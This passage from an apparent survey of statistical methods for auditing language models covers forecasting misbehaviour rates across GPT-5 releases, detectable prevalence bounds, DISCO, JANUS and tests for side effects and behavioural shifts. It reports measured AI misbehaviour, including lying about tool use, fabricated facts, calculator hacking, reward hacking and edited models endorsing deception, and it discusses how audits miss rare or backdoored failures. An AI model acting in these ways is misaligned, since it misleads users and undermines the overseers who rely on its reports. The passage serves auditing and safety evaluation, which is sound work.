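The researchers tried the method on several GPT-5 releases. The strongest test was GPT-5.4, for which they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although after the model's release. These are some of the results, per 100,000 responses:

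| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, where it could be compared with Challenging Prompts, the method was right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts was right in seven.

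But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than forecasting no change from GPT-5.2, though it scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. With the running example's tolerance of 1 in 10,000, both forecasts put 17 of the 20 categories on the correct side of the tolerance. The simulation would have missed two categories above tolerance, calculator hacking and sexual content involving minors, and raised a false alarm about claims to be working in the background.

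The researchers traced most of the largest errors to the simulated environment. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations, so a change in prompts couldn't explain any difference from the real rate. The differences were still large. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of the factor of 21 seen for calculator hacking.

Tools make a faithful environment harder to build, because a model's actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on coding tasks, another model simulated the tools' replies. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had the original conversation, the code and records of past tool replies, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

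### The rarest behaviour a sample can reveal

Williams and colleagues also asked how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before their search might miss it. They assumed that the search finds any kind that appears at least m times in N responses, and that there are at most M new kinds. The detectable prevalence is the smallest rate θ for which

P(fewer than m occurrences in N responses) ≤ α/M.

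Dividing α by M is a Bonferroni correction. It keeps the chance of missing one or more of the M kinds at or below α, if each occurs at a rate of at least θ.

They used m = 10, M = 10 and α = 5%, so each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires each kind to appear about 20 times on average. With roughly 700,000 responses, θ is 20/700,000, or 2.86 in 100,000. The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so under these assumptions none was more common than θ.

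Allowing for 200 kinds of behaviour instead of ten raises the required average only from 20 occurrences to about 25. If each behaviour has its own 4,000 responses, as in the running example, the detectable prevalence is about 6 in 1,000. If the auditor could instead grade all 800,000 responses for every behaviour, it would be about 3 in 100,000. But this works only if all the responses come from one distribution relevant to all 200 behaviours, and prompts written to elicit one behaviour are rarely relevant to the others.

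The rule limits missed behaviours, not false discoveries, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the search catches everything that appears ten times. There is little evidence for this assumption, because the researchers know of only one significant new misalignment in this period, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and they showed only in retrospect that their search would have found it. The rule also applies only to the kind of use in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

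OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra, with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. By the same rule, if there were ten new kinds of misbehaviour, a sample of that size could reliably reveal only those that occur in at least 3.7 in 10,000 tasks. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

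## What have audits of language models with false discovery control found?

No published audit of a language model appears to have used subbagging to decide which behaviours to flag. The closest work, such as Edelhertz and colleagues', uses it to make a model's predictions more stable. Auditors who control false discoveries in language models have mostly tested suspected behaviours on new responses instead, so that they don't confirm a behaviour with the same data that suggested it.

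### How DISCO searches for behaviours

The running example starts from a fixed list of 200 behaviours. Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, study what happens when the auditor has no list. They define a behaviour discovery algorithm as a procedure that sends at most a set number of queries to a model and returns a list of rejected null hypotheses. Their own algorithm, DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes), works in rounds:

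1. A language model proposes a behaviour to test, or picks one that it proposed earlier.
2. It writes a batch of new queries for that behaviour and sends them to the target model.
3. A statistical test turns the responses into a p-value, and the formula κp^(κ−1) turns the p-value into an e-value. The auditor chooses κ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance.
4. The algorithm multiplies the behaviour's running e-value by the new one.
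5. It freezes the behaviour, so that no later round can test it again, once the running e-value reaches a ceiling or the behaviour has had its maximum number of batches. In the main experiments the ceiling was 50 and the maximum was three batches.
6. When the query budget runs out, e-BH selects the final list from all the behaviours tested.

The last step is difficult because the e-BH thresholds are proportional to the number of behaviours, and ordinary e-BH needs an upper limit on that number before the audit begins. An auditor who allows for 100 behaviours and tests only 20 makes every threshold five times as high as necessary. DISCO uses the number tested, but this is risky if the evidence can influence the search.

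For example, suppose two behaviours are both within tolerance. The test of the first gives an e-value of 10 with probability 10% and zero otherwise, and the test of the second gives 20 with probability 5% and zero otherwise. Both are valid e-values. An agent tests the first behaviour and stops if it gets the 10. With one behaviour tested and a 10% target, e-BH flags at 10, so the agent reports a false flag. If the agent gets zero, it tests the second behaviour, and e-BH now flags at 20. The chance of a false flag is 10% + 90% × 5%, or 14.5%, which exceeds the target because the agent decides whether to test the second behaviour after seeing the first result.

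DISCO prevents this by withholding most of the evidence from the model that chooses the next behaviour. That model receives descriptions of earlier behaviours, the number of batches each has had, and a coarse level for each e-value, such as "below the ceiling", but not the responses. Given these levels, the exact e-value of an acceptable behaviour does not affect how many behaviours the search goes on to test.

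The levels still reveal something, and the FDR bound has to allow for that. If e-BH runs at level α, then

FDR ≤ αE + KP,

where K is the largest number of behaviours the budget allows and P is the probability that an acceptable behaviour ever reaches the ceiling. E is the largest expected e-value, over the permitted numbers of batches, of an acceptable behaviour that has stayed below the ceiling. Because E leaves out the luckiest outcomes it can be less than 1, and the bound can then be lower than α. For typical settings and an α of 5%, Madras and colleagues calculate bounds from 4.6% to 11%.

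The proof assumes that the target model doesn't change or remember earlier queries, and that the p-values of acceptable behaviours have a known distribution. The experiments with language models used a version of the bound that the auditor calculates after the run. This version holds only if no acceptable behaviour has reached the ceiling, a condition met with a probability of about 97% on average. If the other 3% is counted as complete failure, a 10% target guarantees an FDR of at most roughly 13%.

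### What DISCO found

Madras and colleagues compared DISCO with five search methods that rely on a language model's judgement and do no statistical testing. One queries the target model about its own behaviour. Another, the investigator agent, chooses its queries adaptively and keeps a research log. The five tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, prompts that produce answers without hedging words, and scenes in which an image model draws cats of a certain colour disproportionately often.

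The estimated false discovery rates (FDRs) of the unguarded methods ranged from about 40% to 100%, though some individual results were better. The FDR depended heavily on which model ran the search. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 83% with a Gemini model and 8% with a Claude model, while the investigator agent had an FDR of 19% with Gemini and 45% with Claude. An auditor therefore can't assume that a search method that is reliable with one model will be reliable with another.

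A simple safeguard is to use half the queries for the search and the other half to test its proposals, then apply e-BH. This brought the FDRs down to around the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. On the task about left- and right-handed people in images, the FDR was still 17% to 29% for four of the five methods. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the proposed behaviours were worded too loosely to test properly.

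These are the average results for some of the methods, with a 10% target wherever there is one:

| Method | True discoveries, text tasks | FDR, text tasks | True discoveries, image tasks | FDR, image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Search in rounds, e-BH with a preset number of behaviours | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | under 1% |
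| DISCO | 7.1 | under 1% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Search in rounds, flag any e-value above 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO more than made up for the loss on average. But on the hardest task, where an image model had to mirror visual patterns, it found only about one true behaviour, compared with 2.3 for the unguarded investigator agent. The DISCO averages include some runs in which the search had access to exact e-values, which weakens the guarantee.

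The rule in the last row appears to weaken the case for FDR control, because it did about as well as DISCO without correcting for the number of behaviours tested. This is probably because most of the proposed behaviours were real, which left few chances for false discoveries. In a synthetic experiment where real effects were sparse, the same rule exceeded its FDR target and DISCO did not. An audit in which 190 of 200 behaviours are acceptable looks more like the synthetic experiment.

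Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues judged discoveries by replication. They sent 100 new queries for each flagged behaviour and counted the behaviour as true if the new p-value was at most 0.05. To estimate the FDR, they mainly used the Storey estimator, which infers the number of false discoveries from how many of the new p-values are large.

Replication with 100 queries works for common behaviours. If the null hypothesis allows a rate of 20%, a behaviour with a true rate of about 31% passes four times in five. But a harmful behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 does not appear in 100 queries about 90% of the time, so most correct discoveries of such behaviours would fail to replicate.

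The search would also need different settings for rare harms. In the experiments, DISCO dropped any behaviour whose e-value fell below 0.99. With the ordinary binomial p-value, a batch without hits has a p-value of 1 and an e-value of κ, which is below 1. In the running example, a first batch of 200 prompts would contain no hits for 82% of the bad behaviours, so DISCO would drop them. Reducing this share to 5% would require about 3,000 prompts per batch.

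### Decoys and a held-out check

An auditor may also want to know which kinds of prompts cause a model's errors. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) test a procedure for this called JANUS. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and measures how much the model's error rate differs between questions with and without each property.

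To see how large a difference can arise by chance, JANUS makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels across the questions. If there are L real properties and K decoys, and R real properties and D decoys show a difference of at least some threshold, the estimated false discovery proportion is

(L/K) × D / max(1, R).

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. It then checks the selected properties on a separate half of the questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

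Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code by looking through linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% when a question needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% when it didn't. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of them closely related to it. It confirmed no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

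The held-out check is useful because selection exaggerates differences. In the first half of the data in a separate analysis of LongBench v2, questions with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than other questions. In the second half, the difference was only five points. The original p-value was 0.008, but a BH adjustment for the 34 properties tested raised it to 0.28.

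JANUS has no proven FDR guarantee, and Repantis and colleagues measured what happens when there is nothing to find. They shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, which makes every reported pattern false, and compared JANUS with BH at the same 10% target:

| Questions from | BH, any pattern selected | BH, after held-out check | JANUS, any pattern selected | JANUS, after held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
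| Linked tables | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The poor result on LongBench v2 comes largely from using too few decoys. If 41 real properties and 100 decoys are all pure noise, with independent differences and no ties, the largest difference belongs to a real property with probability 41/141, or 29%. When that happens, no decoy reaches the threshold set by that difference, so JANUS estimates a false discovery rate of zero and selects the property. With 1,000 decoys, JANUS selected a false pattern in 9.8% of the replays instead of about 23%. BH with exact permutation p-values avoids the problem and selected the same six patterns in the linked tables, so the decoys had no visible benefit.

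Low power is the more serious limit for a small audit. In simulations with one real pattern, JANUS confirmed a difference of ten percentage points in less than 4% of audits. It reached about 80% power only for differences of 36 to 37 points with the two smaller sets of properties, or 46 to 47 points with the 41 properties of LongBench v2. The two benchmarks could therefore contain quite large differences in error rates even though JANUS found none, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge.

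The ten-point minimum would also rule out most patterns in rare harms. If a behaviour with an overall rate of 1 in 1,000 occurs only on Spanish prompts, which make up 5% of the total, its rate on those prompts is 2%, far too low for JANUS to report. A permutation test without the minimum could still find the pattern. If all four hits in 4,000 responses came from Spanish prompts, the p-value would be about 6 in a million. But prompt language would have to be on the list of properties beforehand.

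### Side effects of changing a model

Developers often retrain or edit a model for one purpose and want to know what else changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare the models before and after such a change:

1. Group prompts by topic, and have both models answer all of them.
2. Split the prompts in each group into two sets, keeping all responses to a prompt together.
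3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of responses from the first set, and have it describe how the two models differ.
4. Give that description to another language model, along with single responses from the second set, and have it score which model each response came from.
5. Test whether the scores separate the two models, and apply BH at 5% to the p-values of all the groups.

To test this, Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one validated description matched the persona, even though the researchers had left out the group of prompts about it. Nearly 99% of the groups produced a validated description, but only 65% produced one that matched the persona. The rest usually produced a description of a related but vaguer trait.

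The null hypothesis behind the FDR guarantee is that the description doesn't help to tell the two models apart, so a description can pass the test because one part of it is useful, even if the rest is wrong. Pope and colleagues make the same point and advise against reading every clause of a validated description as an accurate account of the change.

They then examined three real changes to Llama models. The table shows the average number of validated descriptions over three runs, with the number of groups tested in brackets.

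| Change | Statements about personality and values (135) | Open-ended text completions (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edits had the most surprising side effects. The edited model often drifted into unrelated material about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because some of the edits were about such places. It also endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception more often. A conventional test of only yes/no answers showed almost no change. The unlearning mostly left the model's values unchanged but made it worse at completing factual text.

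Some of these changes matter for safety, but all of them are changes in typical responses, and Pope and colleagues warn that the method may miss rare or adversarial failures. If the new model shows a harmful behaviour in 1 of 1,000 responses, a set of 20 examples has about a 2% chance of including it, so the first language model would rarely have an example of it to describe.

Validation would be just as difficult. Pope and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well a description separates the models. The AUC is the probability that a random response from one model scores higher than a random response from the other, so 0.5 is chance. The validated descriptions all had AUCs of about 0.57 or more. For a behaviour that only one model ever shows, an AUC of 0.57 corresponds to that model showing it in 14% of responses. A rate of 1 in 1,000 gives an AUC of 0.5005 at best.

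### Testing for a change in one behaviour

If the auditor already knows which behaviour to watch, a more direct test is possible. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a current model with an earlier version, such as one that a regulator has certified. Both models answer the same new prompt, and a scoring tool gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The test bets against the claim that the scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε. Each prompt multiplies the money by

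(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the old model's score and b′ the new one's. The function φ, which stays between −1/2 and 1/2, is a small neural network trained on earlier batches to make the bet profitable. The auditor concludes that the behaviour has changed if the money reaches 20 times the original stake, the usual e-value threshold for a 5% limit on false alarms.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models to different degrees. With up to 2,000 prompts and a tolerance of zero, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared a model with itself.

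Few prompts are enough to detect a change in toxicity because the scores shift on many prompts at once. Rare yes/no behaviours need many more, because the limits on φ mean that a hit from the new model can at most double the e-value. The test therefore needs at least five more hits from the new model than from the old one, which takes about 5,000 prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. For e-BH to flag one behaviour out of 200, the e-value must reach 2,000, which takes at least 11 extra hits and about 11,000 prompts. The likelihood ratio in the running example grows much faster, by a factor of ten per hit, because it compares the model with a fixed tolerance instead of another model's unknown rate.

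Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. They also leave open how to set tolerances for several behaviours at once. Tools for combining such tests exist, and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) suggests using e-BH to control the FDR over a long series of model updates.

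*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead tests whether changing a prompt or a model changes the meaning of the responses. Its method samples many responses with and without the change, measures how similar they are to each other, and calculates a p-value by shuffling them between the two groups. The method can test many changes with controlled error rates, but it detects only differences that affect the similarity scores, and one harmful response among a thousand ordinary ones would barely change those scores.

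### Correcting for the number of tests is not enough

An audit can correct for hundreds of tests and still produce mostly false discoveries if it tests the wrong null hypothesis. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on bias against people with several marginalised identities. Many audits flag a combination, such as Muslim women, when the model's responses differ more from the baseline than they do for either identity alone. If a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression, adding the two effects puts Muslim women five points from the baseline in Euclidean distance. These audits would then flag Muslim women even though the combination has no effect of its own.

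Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets in which effects only add up and tested 738 combinations in each. The usual criterion, with a test of whether identity matters at all, flagged an average of 66 combinations per dataset. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09. It controls the familywise error rate rather than the FDR. When they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, their method made at least one false flag in 20% of datasets, above its 5% target, though the other published methods did so in at least 73%.

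In an audit of 13 open models with 10,000 invented Indian personas, the usual criterion flagged 52 combinations per model and the new method flagged about 22. Only about nine were on both lists. The new method missed an interaction between caste and class because there was too little data. The interaction appeared in 12 of the 13 models when the researchers varied only the identities in each persona.

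Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use BH to list documents that a developer probably used for training. They compare every document with the same set of documents known to be outside the training data, which makes the p-values dependent. They prove that BH still controls the FDR if the unused documents on the list are exchangeable with those in the comparison set. An auditor of behaviours could seldom assume this, because prompts about weapons are not interchangeable with prompts about self-harm.

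### Could these designs find a rare harm?

The table compares the four designs closest to an audit of many behaviours. The effect sizes for DISCO and the side-effects method come from the calculations above, which are based on their validation steps.

| Design | New data for confirmation | Dependence between tests | Effect it can reliably detect or has validated | Harmful behaviours tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
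| DISCO (Madras and colleagues) | New queries in every round | Any dependence, but the search sees only coarse evidence | A rate of about 31% where 20% is allowed | No |
| JANUS (Repantis and colleagues) | Half of the questions | No FDR guarantee | A difference of 36 to 47 percentage points | No, only wrong answers |
| Side effects (Pope and colleagues) | Separate prompts in each group | BH, with its usual conditions | A behaviour in about 14% of one model's responses and none of the other's | Some, such as endorsing deception |
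| Change in one behaviour (Richter and colleagues) | New prompts in every batch | Only one behaviour tested at a time | A broad shift in toxicity, with hundreds of prompts | Toxicity |

All four need effects that are at least a hundred times larger than 1 in 1,000, or that show up across many responses. This limit depends partly on the number of prompts, since more prompts would make smaller effects detectable, but none of the experiments shows false discovery control working on harms as rare as those in the running example.

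Audits that do target serious harms tend to use simpler statistics. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tests whether automated auditors find more misbehaviour when given extra material. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor and a DeepSeek model as the target, giving the auditor transcripts raised the average score for reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) from 1.7 to 4.8. Each condition had only about 20 runs, and the p-values in the results table are not corrected for multiple tests. Two of the p-values for compliance with harmful requests were 0.055 and 0.038, and BH at 5% would flag neither, even if those were the only two tests.

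*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) comes closer to the pooled test in the running example. It rewrites harmful requests with misspellings, as role-play, or in Chinese or French, counts how often the model complies across these versions, and applies an exact binomial test. But its threshold is a compliance rate of 40%, 4,000 times the example's tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

With so little power, treating "no harm found" as a pass is dangerous. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulates an upgrade that affects 32 kinds of use, with 512 observations of each. For one kind of use, the new model performs slightly worse than the developer allows. A rule that blocks the upgrade only if a Bonferroni-corrected test detects harm released the harmful model in 99.7% of trials. A rule that requires evidence of acceptable performance for every kind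 of use released it in 2.6%. The stricter rule also makes it harder to release a safe model, because the model has to pass all 32 tests.
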